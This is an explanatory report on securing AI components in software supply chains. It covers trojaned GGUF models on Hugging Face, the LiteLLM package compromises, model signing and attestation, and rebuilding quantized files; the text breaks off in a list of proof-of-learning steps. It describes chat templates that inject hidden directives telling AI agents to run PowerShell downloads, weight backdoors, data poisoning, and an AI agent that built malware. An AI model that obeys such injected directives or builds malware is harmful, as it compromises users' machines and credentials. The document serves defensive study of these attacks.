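# Provenance records, fuzzing and adversarial training for AI components in software supply chains

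## What an AI component is and how it can be compromised

Many software products now contain artificial intelligence (AI) models that the products' developers did not train. The developers download a model, often for free, along with the files needed to run it, and add it to their product much as they would any other outside code. An *AI component* is such a model, or a file or program needed to train, load or run one. It reaches the product through a *software supply chain*, the series of people, tools and storage sites that handle it on the way. Any stored file or set of files that passes along the chain is an *artifact*. Developers who are unsure whether to trust a component can use three techniques. They can read its *provenance record*, a statement of where an artifact came from and which inputs and steps produced it. They can use *fuzzing*, which means running the component automatically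 on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. They can also use *adversarial training*, which means training the model on attacks generated against it so that it learns to withstand them.

Much of the traffic in open models goes through Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload a model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on 27 November, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories there. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. The title overstates this result because, as the article notes, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and the number of infected machines is unknown. Five is also a very small share of more than three million repositories, but the scan examined chat templates and file layout, so the count excludes any harmful behavior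 trained into a model.

All five repositories held files in GGUF, a format that stores everything needed to run a language model on an ordinary computer in one file. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata, a table of the model's tensors (its blocks of numbers), some padding, and the numbers themselves. Programs that run these files read only the bytes that the header points to and ignore the rest. This let an account called Mir2k append a Windows trojan after the last tensor in two models without affecting how they loaded or answered. In one model, the trojan was an uncompressed program, followed by about half a megabyte of filler to defeat scanners that look only at the end of a file. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed every recognizable file signature.

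According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, so at first nothing triggered the trojan inside them. A chat template is a small program inside the model file that assembles the text the model reads before each reply. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with versions that added a message, invisible in the chat window, telling the model to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), if the user pasted that line into a terminal, it searched the user's folders for the largest GGUF file, extracted the trojan from the end of that file and ran it. The trojan could then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Someone who downloaded the model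 on 25 November and read its template would have found nothing wrong with the template, even though the trojan was already on their disk.

The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and carried no trojan. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system directive telling any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to carry it out. Düzgün could not recover the script. Researchers had already shown hidden template instructions in laboratory tests, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of the Mir2k combination of an appended program and a template switched on days later.

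Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but this did not remove the copies people had already made. KIberblick found one still on offer at Ollama, another site for models, with 173 downloads. Its editors used the file's *digest* to identify it without downloading the model. A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The digest in Ollama's listing matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file. A matching digest shows that two files are the same, but KIberblick warns that it is no evidence that either is harmless.

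### The parts of a downloaded model

Most of a model consists of its *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that only a small number of organizations typically train a model from scratch. Everyone else starts from weights those organizations released, and many people then alter them. Some fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own data. Some average several models into one. Very many use *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. The altered model often circulates under the original's name although it behaves slightly differently, and it may come from someone the user doesn't know. All five repositories in the November scan advertised "uncensored"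 variants, models from which somebody has removed the safety training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on Hugging Face in July.

The *tokenizer* converts text into numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model can process. The model must use the same vocabulary it was trained with, so developers normally publish the tokenizer and model together. The chat template usually comes from the model's developer too, but anyone who repackages the model can rewrite the template. In formats other than GGUF, the template is in a separate small file, which makes it even easier to replace. The *configuration* is a text file that describes the model's internal structure and specifies the code that should load it.

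*Loader code* reads all of this into memory. It usually belongs to a general library shared by thousands of projects, such as Hugging Face's transformers, though an uploader may also bundle their own Python files. The *serving engine*, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, then runs the model and answers requests. Most of these engines come from open-source projects with no connection to the model's developer. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the way an engine translates the model's operations for a particular chip can change the numerical results even when the weights stay the same.

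Their paper also distinguishes weights from human-readable files. People can work out what a chat template, a configuration file or a loader script will do by reading it, but they cannot do this with weights. Engineers can compare two versions of a script line by line, but comparing two sets of weights produces a very long list of changed numbers without showing what the changes mean.

To measure how much outside code a full AI system brings in, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection through training to serving. They included a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then used each project's package manager to list its dependencies, the dependencies of those packages, and so on. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and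 resolve to 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. The projects an operator chooses account for 82.6 million of those lines, and the packages they bring in account for nearly four times as many.

The authors put this stack together themselves, and someone who only runs a small model on a laptop depends on far less. For an organization that uses the whole stack, the count is if anything too low, because it leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, as well as things that no package manager lists, such as graphics drivers.

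### Six ways a component can fail its user

Some of these failures require an attacker inside the supply chain, while others require only an attacker who can send input to the component. A bug can exist without any attacker, but someone may later exploit it.

1. A swapped file. Someone replaces an artifact with another, as Mir2k did with the templates, or passes off a different artifact as the one the user wanted. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer came across a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. As HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) relates, the impostor had copied the original's description almost word for word. It had over 200,000 downloads and a place among the site's top trending repositories, so popularity was no protection.

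2. Malicious loader code. The fake Privacy Filter came with a file called loader.py, which fetched and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines. The same thing can happen less visibly. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a find by the security company JFrog from November 2026, a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's own Python code. If a user had allowed the loader to run code from the repository, that code ran before the loader had read any weights. An AI agent had built the trap and set it off on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. JFrog found no other victim.

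3. A bug in a parser or server. A parser is the code that reads a file format, and an honest mistake in one can let a malformed file or request take over the machine. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 projects that people use to build and run language models. Over four fifths were of kinds familiar from any other software. Another 54 came from careless handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets, most often because loading a model file could execute code hidden in it. The authors then examined 63,243 services that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely.

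4. Poisoned training data. An attacker who can alter a little of what a model learns from can alter what it does. In their survey of earlier work, Cesarano and Monperrus cite a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical for 60 dollars. In another study they cite, contaminating 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant hidden behavior in one type of model.

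5. A hostile input at run time. Here every file may be exactly what its maker intended. The attacker simply sends the finished model an *adversarial example*, an input altered or chosen on purpose to make it give a wrong or unsafe output. The damage can spread beyond a bad answer when other software acts on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues count 24 vulnerabilities in which a program failed to check a model's output, some of which let an attacker run code through the model.

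6. A backdoor in the weights. A *backdoor* is hidden behavior, planted in a component, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The timdedid template had one, and anyone who opened the template could read it. When the backdoor is in the weights there is nothing to read. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an early demonstration by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, in which a maliciously trained model passed the standard tests and still obeyed inputs of the attacker's choosing.

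### LiteLLM, compromised twice in one year

Most of the code around a model is ordinary software, with the same weaknesses as other software. For example, LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company reach models from many providers through a single interface. Because it holds the company's access keys to all of those providers, it is an attractive target. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

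The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. Attackers had compromised the scanner, and LiteLLM's developers believe this is how the attackers obtained its publishing credentials. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to a domain that resembled the company's. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* adds that engineers noticed the malware only because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed.

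LiteLLM reported that the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, a figure that deserves more weight because PyPI's staff imposed the quarantine. People and automated systems downloaded the compromised versions more than 119,000 times in that period. PyPI's engineers estimate that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so fetched the newest one. Users of the official container image, which fixes the exact version of each dependency, were not affected.

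The developers rebuilt their release process after this, and the October attackers took over the new one. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when someone committed a file containing a master key to a public repository. Colleagues quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the commit and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental internal system and found a login token for the account that owns LiteLLM's GitHub organization and controls all its source code. The attacker used that token to collect two engineers' tokens and redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the code.

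A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Version 1.107.0 went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The team froze it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, whether or not anyone used LiteLLM.

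Neither attack involved a fault in a model, and testing a model would not have revealed either one. The October release is more troubling for anyone who relies on records of origin, because LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A *signature* is a mark that someone computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A user who checked whether the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline would have correctly found that it did.

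Developers check a component's provenance to learn where it came from and who has changed it since. They fuzz it to find inputs that break it, regardless of who made it or how honestly. In adversarial training, they assume that someone will choose inputs to mislead the model, and try to make it withstand them.

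## Signatures, training attestations and bills of materials

A provenance record is of little use unless its reader can tell who wrote it and whether anyone has altered it since. Most models on public sites come with a model card, a description written by the uploader. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that nothing prevents the uploader from making false claims in it. Some publishers therefore add *attestations*, which are signed statements about an artifact, tied to it by its digest. The signature shows who made the statement and the digest shows exactly which files it concerns, but neither shows that the statement is true.

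In the simplest attestation, a publisher claims only to have released certain files. For models, the leading format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of the OMS software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025).

### How a publisher signs a model

A model is usually a folder of files rather than a single package. A publisher could sign each file separately, but then users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and files from different releases could get mixed together. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signature over a list of everything in the folder. OMS works this way:

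1. The signing program computes a digest of every file. It can work on many files in parallel, and it can split a very large file into portions and hash each one.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a *manifest*, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest. It can also compute one root digest for the whole list, which lets other documents refer to the model by a single value.
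3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Its statements have a *subject*, which names the artifacts and their digests, and a *predicate*, which holds whatever the signer claims about them.
4. It places the statement in an envelope, a small file format that keeps a message together with its signature, and signs it. The publisher may use a private key of its own, a company certificate or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing service.
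5. If the publisher uses Sigstore, the program enters the signature in a public log.
6. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the list. The model passes only if every file matches.

Sigstore was built because private keys are inconvenient to manage, and a thief who copies one can sign with it until the owner notices. Sigstore creates a new pair of keys for each signing. The publisher logs in with an existing account, which can belong to a person or an automated training job, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate binding the new public key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. An entry in Sigstore's log is evidence that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify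 the model years later.

The signature, the certificate and the proof of the log entry go into a separate file beside the model. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, this leaves the model's own files unchanged, so the same method works for any model format.

### What happens when one byte changes

Suppose a model consists of two absurdly small files. The file weights.bin contains the three letters "abc", and template.txt contains the word "hello". The publisher hashes both with SHA-256, a common hash function, and signs the manifest. On the way to the user, somebody changes the "h" in the template to a capital, which alters one byte. The user's program then finds the following (each digest really has 64 characters, of which the table gives the first eight):

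| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | yes |
| template.txt | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | no |

Verification fails, and the user learns which file differs, but not what changed in it. If the attacker edited the manifest to list 185f8db3, the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. No known computer could find a different template with the same full 64-character digest, which begins 2cf24dba.

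It is much easier for the attacker to sign the altered files under another name. Anyone can open an account and get a Sigstore certificate for it, so the signature would be valid but would not be the publisher's. The user therefore gives the OMS verification command both the expected identity and the service that authenticates it, since the same user name at another service may belong to someone else.

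The attacker could also leave the files alone and offer an old release with a known flaw. The publisher signed that release, so the signature is valid and comes from the right signer. Only a user who asks for an exact revision, by its digest or commit number, will notice the substitution. A fixed revision also protects against a publisher who turns hostile, as Mir2k did by switching on the malicious templates days after the upload. Signing would not have prevented this, because Mir2k could have signed both versions.

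The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) considers a common arrangement in which the publisher signs the weights but leaves the templates and metadata editable. An attacker can then change the model's behavior through a template without invalidating any signature. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs would stop this attack. The verifier should also reject files the manifest does not list, or someone could add a malicious loader to a folder of correctly signed weights.

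### Checking again at load time

CoSAI advises users to verify a model as soon as they download it and again just before they load it into memory, because the file could be altered in between. Verifying large files takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that GPT2-XL, which is small by current standards at 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. They worry that operators will drop the check to save time.

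The Sentry system does its hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. Ordinary hash functions suit a GPU badly because they work through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry can instead use a Merkle tree, which splits the file into blocks, hashes each block independently, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. This lets the GPU process thousands of blocks at once. Sentry can also record a digest for each layer of a model, so someone who fine-tunes a few layers can show that the rest are unchanged.

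For datasets Sentry offers another method, lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of the individual items. For two sets S₁ and S₂ with no items in common,

LtHash(S₁ ∪ S₂) = LtHash(S₁) + LtHash(S₂),

where the addition discards anything carried past a fixed number of digits. Someone who adds new examples to a dataset can update its digest without hashing the old examples again. Because sums come out the same in any order, an attacker could otherwise rearrange the blocks of a file without changing the total, so each block's position has to go into its digest.

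With Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi measured speedups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets over hashing on an ordinary processor. Sentry assumes that the machine doing the check is sound.

### Claims about how a model was made

Besides attesting to the identity of the files, a signer can change the predicate to make two other kinds of claim in the same envelope, which CoSAI describes. A provenance claim has the form "process P made this model from inputs I". A property claim has the form "this model has property P", such as a certain score on a certain test. Every claim includes the words "as attested by identity A", and CoSAI advises users to decide whether they trust A before looking at what A claims.

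Provenance claims usually use the vocabulary of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a software producer protects its build process. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record names the build system and gives the build's instructions, parameters, environment variables and digests of its inputs. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues describe Google's practice and treat training as another kind of build. The training service replaces the build system, and the dataset and any earlier model replace the source code and libraries.

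In-toto can cover a longer chain. Each party signs a record of its own step, listing the digests of its input and output files. A verifier can then check that the cleaned dataset from one step is the same one that entered training, and that the released weights are the ones training produced. If the weights are first signed at publication, an insider could have changed them after training ended, and the signature would cover the changed version. CoSAI recommends signing both when training ends and at publication.

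The digests identify the data without revealing it, which suits companies that keep their training data secret. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose arranging the digests of individual training examples in a Merkle tree. The trainer would publish a single digest and could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the set.

All of this depends on the trainer having used the dataset whose digest appears in the record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that no efficient cryptographic method can bind a statement about training data to the resulting model. A dishonest trainer can therefore list a clean dataset and train on another.

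A *trusted execution environment* would make this harder. It is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the computer, including the administrator. The hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems built on this idea. Atlas uses Intel's version of the technology to record the steps of training and later use in a public ledger. Laminator produces signed cards about a model's training and statistical properties. AICert uses a simpler security chip, which records the software a computer started with. AICert ties the training settings, dataset digests and final weights to that record, but it supports only fine-tuning, inside one prepared software container.

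Hardware attestation needs specific hardware, which adds cost and ties the user to a supplier. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the hardware's protected areas by observing side effects such as timing. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody yet uses hardware attestation at the scale of the largest training runs.

### AIBoMGen, a training service that writes its own records

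Vandendriessche and colleagues, most of them at Ghent University, wanted to produce trustworthy training records without special hardware. Their prototype, AIBoMGen, is a training service that acts as a neutral observer. It writes a record for every job, so the person requesting the training never writes their own.

The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which fetches the files and trains the model in an isolated container, recording the settings, container image and computing resource use as it runs. When training ends, the worker hashes the inputs and outputs, lists the digests in a signed in-toto record, and writes and signs a bill of materials that refers to this record. Anyone with the service's public key can confirm that both documents are genuine and that a given file matches one the worker hashed.

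To make these records believable, AIBoMGen gives users much less control than machine learning engineers are used to. Users cannot run their own scripts, open a command line on the worker or choose another framework. They can only run a few approved TensorFlow procedures, which train models to classify items or predict numbers from tables and images. The designers imposed these limits because a user whose code ran on the worker could interfere with the recording and get the service to sign a false account. Uploaded models can also carry code, so the service loads them in a restricted mode. The designers concede that many standard training workflows rely on custom scripts and containers. Protected hardware might eventually let users bring their own code, but for now they cannot train a language model on AIBoMGen.

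Producing the records takes little time. When the authors increased training from 5 to 100 passes over the data, the average training time rose from 13 to 231 seconds, while producing the record took about 0.4 seconds throughout. But hashing time depends on file size, which longer training does not increase, so this result is a poor guide to models of many gigabytes.

The paper describes several remaining risks. An attacker might break out of the container, or find a flaw in the service that lets a job finish without a record. The prototype signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole it could forge records for any model. The service checks that a dataset has the right structure, but a correctly formatted dataset full of poisoned examples would still pass, and the record would give its digest accurately.

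### Bills of materials and the missing entries

A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what a product or model contains or was built from. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare it to a list of ingredients and contrast it with signed provenance, which also covers how the maker combined them. Bills of materials are mainly useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component, because a company that keeps them can search for which of its products are affected.

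The two common formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and list packages, versions, suppliers and licenses. Both now cover AI as well. CycloneDX treats a model as another component, with its own origin and license. SPDX can describe models, datasets and the relationships between them, such as which dataset a model was trained on. Vandendriessche and colleagues give a fuller list of contents, proposed by the company Manifest Cyber: the model's name, version, authors and architecture, the datasets, the software it needs, its intended uses, and when and with what tool the bill of materials was made.

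Neither format guarantees that its entries are accurate. In Manifest Cyber's proposal, the developer fills them in by hand, without digests or signatures. ALOHA, a tool that generates a bill of materials for any model on Hugging Face, uses the information the uploader supplied, so it reproduces the uploader's mistakes and omissions.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 for a study of licensing, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). The metadata listed a base model, the earlier model from which the uploader had started, for only 29.6% of models, and at least one training dataset for only 7.1% (136,890 models). Models trained from scratch have no base model to list, but few organizations train from scratch, so this can explain only a small part of the missing base model entries.

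Even a completed entry may not lead to a dataset. Among the more popular models and their ancestors, Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 distinct dataset names and could match 10,193 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. A name also identifies a dataset less precisely than a digest, since the owner can change the contents and keep the name. The figures are more than a year old, and the site has since grown to over three million models, but there is no particular reason to think that the newer uploaders are more careful.

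### How many models carry a signature

Signatures were rarer still in what appears to be the latest published count for Hugging Face, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024). The site lets people sign individual changes to a model with a long-lived key. People had signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes in 2023 (0.06%), and the site's own check accepted only 296 of those signatures. Each signature covers only one change, so a model may combine signed and unsigned changes. Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share of models with such signatures at under 2%.

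Ordinary code is signed more often, but still infrequently. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion changes in a very large archive of public source code. It did not establish that the signatures were valid, and it notes that people who sign tend to be more security-conscious.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what makes people sign software. Rules requiring signatures had a measurable effect, but news of major attacks and new government guidance did not. Maven Central, the main collection of Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. But over a quarter of those signatures failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired or missing key. Docker Hub, which gives publishers a dedicated signing tool, had few signatures, but none were faulty.

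This suggests that signing will spread when the sites that host models sign them. Some have begun to do so. NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its NGC catalog in the OMS format, and according to CoSAI it has done so for everything published there since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's site for models and datasets, in which the site automatically signed each model during upload under the uploader's account name, so uploaders did not have to change how they worked. A 2026 count of signed models might therefore be quite different from the 2023 figures, at least on those sites.

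### Valid signatures on bad files

A signature authenticates harmful content as readily as good content. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured this in a related setting, where several AI agents work on a task together. One agent extracts the requirements from a text and signs them, and the others act on the signed version. The researchers inserted a malicious line into the text before the signing. With gpt-oss-20b, unsafe commits rose from 11.1% to 63.9%, and every one of them followed from requirements that the injected line had corrupted and the signature had preserved as written.

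Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that most people who run models on their own computers use quantized files, which usually come from someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights. A converter who plants a backdoor can validly sign the resulting file, and nothing in that signature connects the file to the original. A draft standard for AI attestations records the digests of the original, the converted file and the conversion tool, but users must trust the converter's account unless they repeat the conversion.

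Anyone who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures with it. Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce this risk because there is no old key to copy, but an attacker can steal the signer's account instead. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, each of which could have let an attacker upload files as someone else. If a site signs every upload under the uploader's name, an attacker with such a token would presumably get the signature too. The attackers who took over LiteLLM's release pipeline did not need to sign anything themselves, because the pipeline did the signing.

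Dataset digests have a similar weakness. Publishers often distribute very large image datasets as lists of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated a 60-dollar poisoning attack that exploited this. Some of the addresses belonged to domains whose registration had expired, so anyone could buy the domains and serve different pictures to later users. If the publisher had listed a digest for each picture, users could have detected the swap. But if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher computed its digest, it would still pass verification.

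### Trust in the attestor, and what a public log adds

With most software, a suspicious user can also rebuild the program from its source code and check whether the same file comes out. This normally fails for a trained model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding gives 1. A GPU performs thousands of additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but they accumulate over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights.

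An attacker who takes control of a company's training cluster could produce a model with a backdoor and sign valid attestations for it. A skeptic who repeated the training on clean machines would get a different digest, but this would not prove tampering, because the digest would also differ for a model without a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto do not close this gap but "relocate it", since the user has to trust whoever attested to the file instead of the file itself.

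I find no way around this argument in the designs above. AIBoMGen requires trust in the people who run the service and guard its key, and a trusted execution environment requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A buyer may reasonably prefer these parties to an anonymous uploader, but still has to take their word. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest relying on that word less, by checking every repeatable step directly and using attestation only for the training itself.

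Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that detecting such attacks is valuable, even though technical measures may never prevent them. They base their approach on the system that protects secure websites. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognize websites. Engineers then set up public logs of certificates that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A false certificate can still appear in a log, but the website's owner can see it there and object.

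A log of model signatures would work similarly. Everyone who downloads a given version can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, so a compromised site cannot give one customer a different copy unnoticed. A publisher who watches the log can see any signature made in its name, including one made with a stolen account. A publisher who signs a harmful model cannot later deny it. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hosting sites can introduce signing without waiting for every tool and framework to change, in reply to the objection that all this is premature and too expensive.

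The log helps catch forged entries only if somebody checks it, and publishers who sign with their own keys need not use it at all. It also won't reveal a backdoor in a model that the publisher signed in good faith, because that entry looks like all the others. If somebody finds the backdoor by other means, investigators can then look up the model's digest in the records of later models to see which ones started from it, provided that their makers recorded a base model.

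## Checking a claimed origin without trusting the record

A user who does not trust an attestor can sometimes check a claim of origin directly. The most reliable way is *re-derivation*, independently repeating a recorded step and comparing the result with the published artifact byte for byte. This already works for much ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt. Rounding differences make re-derivation impractical for training a large model, but quantization is a much smaller calculation that runs on an ordinary processor, and the same program on the same machine produces the same quantized file every time.

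### Rebuilding a quantized file

Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could rebuild the models that people actually download. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that held no weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198. They describe a quantized file Q as the result of a transformation T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here W is the full-precision weights and θ is the recipe, the number format chosen for each tensor. C is an optional calibration file, and M is the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. E is the environment: the release of the quantization program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor. To pass, a repository had to make W and any calibration file available and record E.

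None of the 198 files passed, which was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the environment. A follow-up search of the model cards found 19 that named the llama.cpp release used for quantization, but none that gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. A verifier can still try to rebuild a file without this record by guessing environments and checking whether the result matches, which would have worked for at least three of the 198.

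For 148 repositories, the weights and any calibration file were obtainable, and only the record of version and environment was missing. That count is lenient because it accepts the weights of the declared base model, which are the wrong weights if the publisher fine-tuned the model before quantizing it. Only 111 repositories passed when the repository itself had to hold a full-precision file.

The environment matters because of how the program calculates the values it stores. It divides the weights into small blocks, sets a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number that roughly equals the weight when multiplied by the scale. In most popular formats, it tries several candidate scales and keeps the one that gives the smallest error.

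The search computes many expressions of the form a × b + c. Some builds round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Others use *floating-point contraction*, which fuses the two operations and rounds only once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, with a = b = 1.01 and c = −1.02. The product is 1.0201. A build that rounds it to 1.02 before adding gets 0, while a build with contraction gets 0.0001. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, a difference this small can change which one the search picks, and therefore the numbers stored for the whole block.

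Compilers for Arm processors, such as those in recent Apple computers, often use contraction by default, while a standard build for x86, the processor family in most PCs, does not. Liu and Tsai quantized one model on both. The results differed in three of the four formats they tried, with about 0.22% of the weights changed in the most popular one. The fourth format, which has no scale search, gave the same result on both. Turning contraction off made all four formats identical on both machines, with no measurable loss of quality. A developer who had already reported the problem proposed this setting for llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

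The researchers then tried to rebuild eight published files, two from each of four Qwen model repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the model card, they matched one of the eight. One reason was that a label such as "Q4_K_M" names a preset that assigns a format to each tensor, but the publisher had departed from the preset for three of the models, keeping some tensors at full precision and storing others at five, six or eight bits. Each published file's header lists the formats actually used. Using that list and turning contraction off, they matched seven of the eight files on x86.

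Only five files matched on Arm, because the two kinds of processor store blocks of zeros with different bytes. The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which uses whatever special instructions the builder's processor supports. None of the six builds tried reproduced it.

They compared the tensors rather than the whole files because the program writes local folder names into the header. Matching tensors would not have exposed Mir2k's altered templates or the trojan after the last tensor, so a verifier also has to check the rest of the file.

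The calibration file caused a separate problem. A publisher makes one by running the model over sample text and recording how much each weight matters, and the scale search then gives priority to preserving the important weights. When the authors regenerated one calibration file from the same model and text, all 186 entries differed from the originals, though typically by only about 0.0055%. Quantizing with the regenerated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file, with its digest in the signed record, and has to trust that the publisher chose it honestly.

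A converter's signature on Q does not link Q to W, so the only way to connect them is to recompute Q from W. Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of all the inputs, including the environment. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and post their results in a public log, so most users would not have to repeat it themselves.

A verifier who accepts a near match can miss tampering. When the authors changed stored numbers by one step at random places, each change moved a weight about twenty times as far as a typical honest difference, so heavy tampering was easy to detect. But a verifier who had to allow for all the environments they studied could miss changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about two million weights in their test model. Targeted changes were even harder to detect. Small edits to the numbers that represent a single word made the model complete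 "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the edits did not show up in any of the authors' statistics.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file is no better. If someone has altered m of its N blocks, the chance that a sample of k blocks includes an altered one is

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them are altered, a sample of about 810,000 is enough for a 95% chance of catching one. If only one is altered, the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file.

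An exact match proves that the converter carried out this one step faithfully. If W was already harmful, or if somebody built it to become harmful only when quantized, a faithful rebuild reproduces the harm.

### Proof-of-learning

Repeating an entire training run costs as much as the original. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a verifier repeat only parts of it:

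1. During training, the trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, every k steps. The trainer also records which examples went into each step, digests of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
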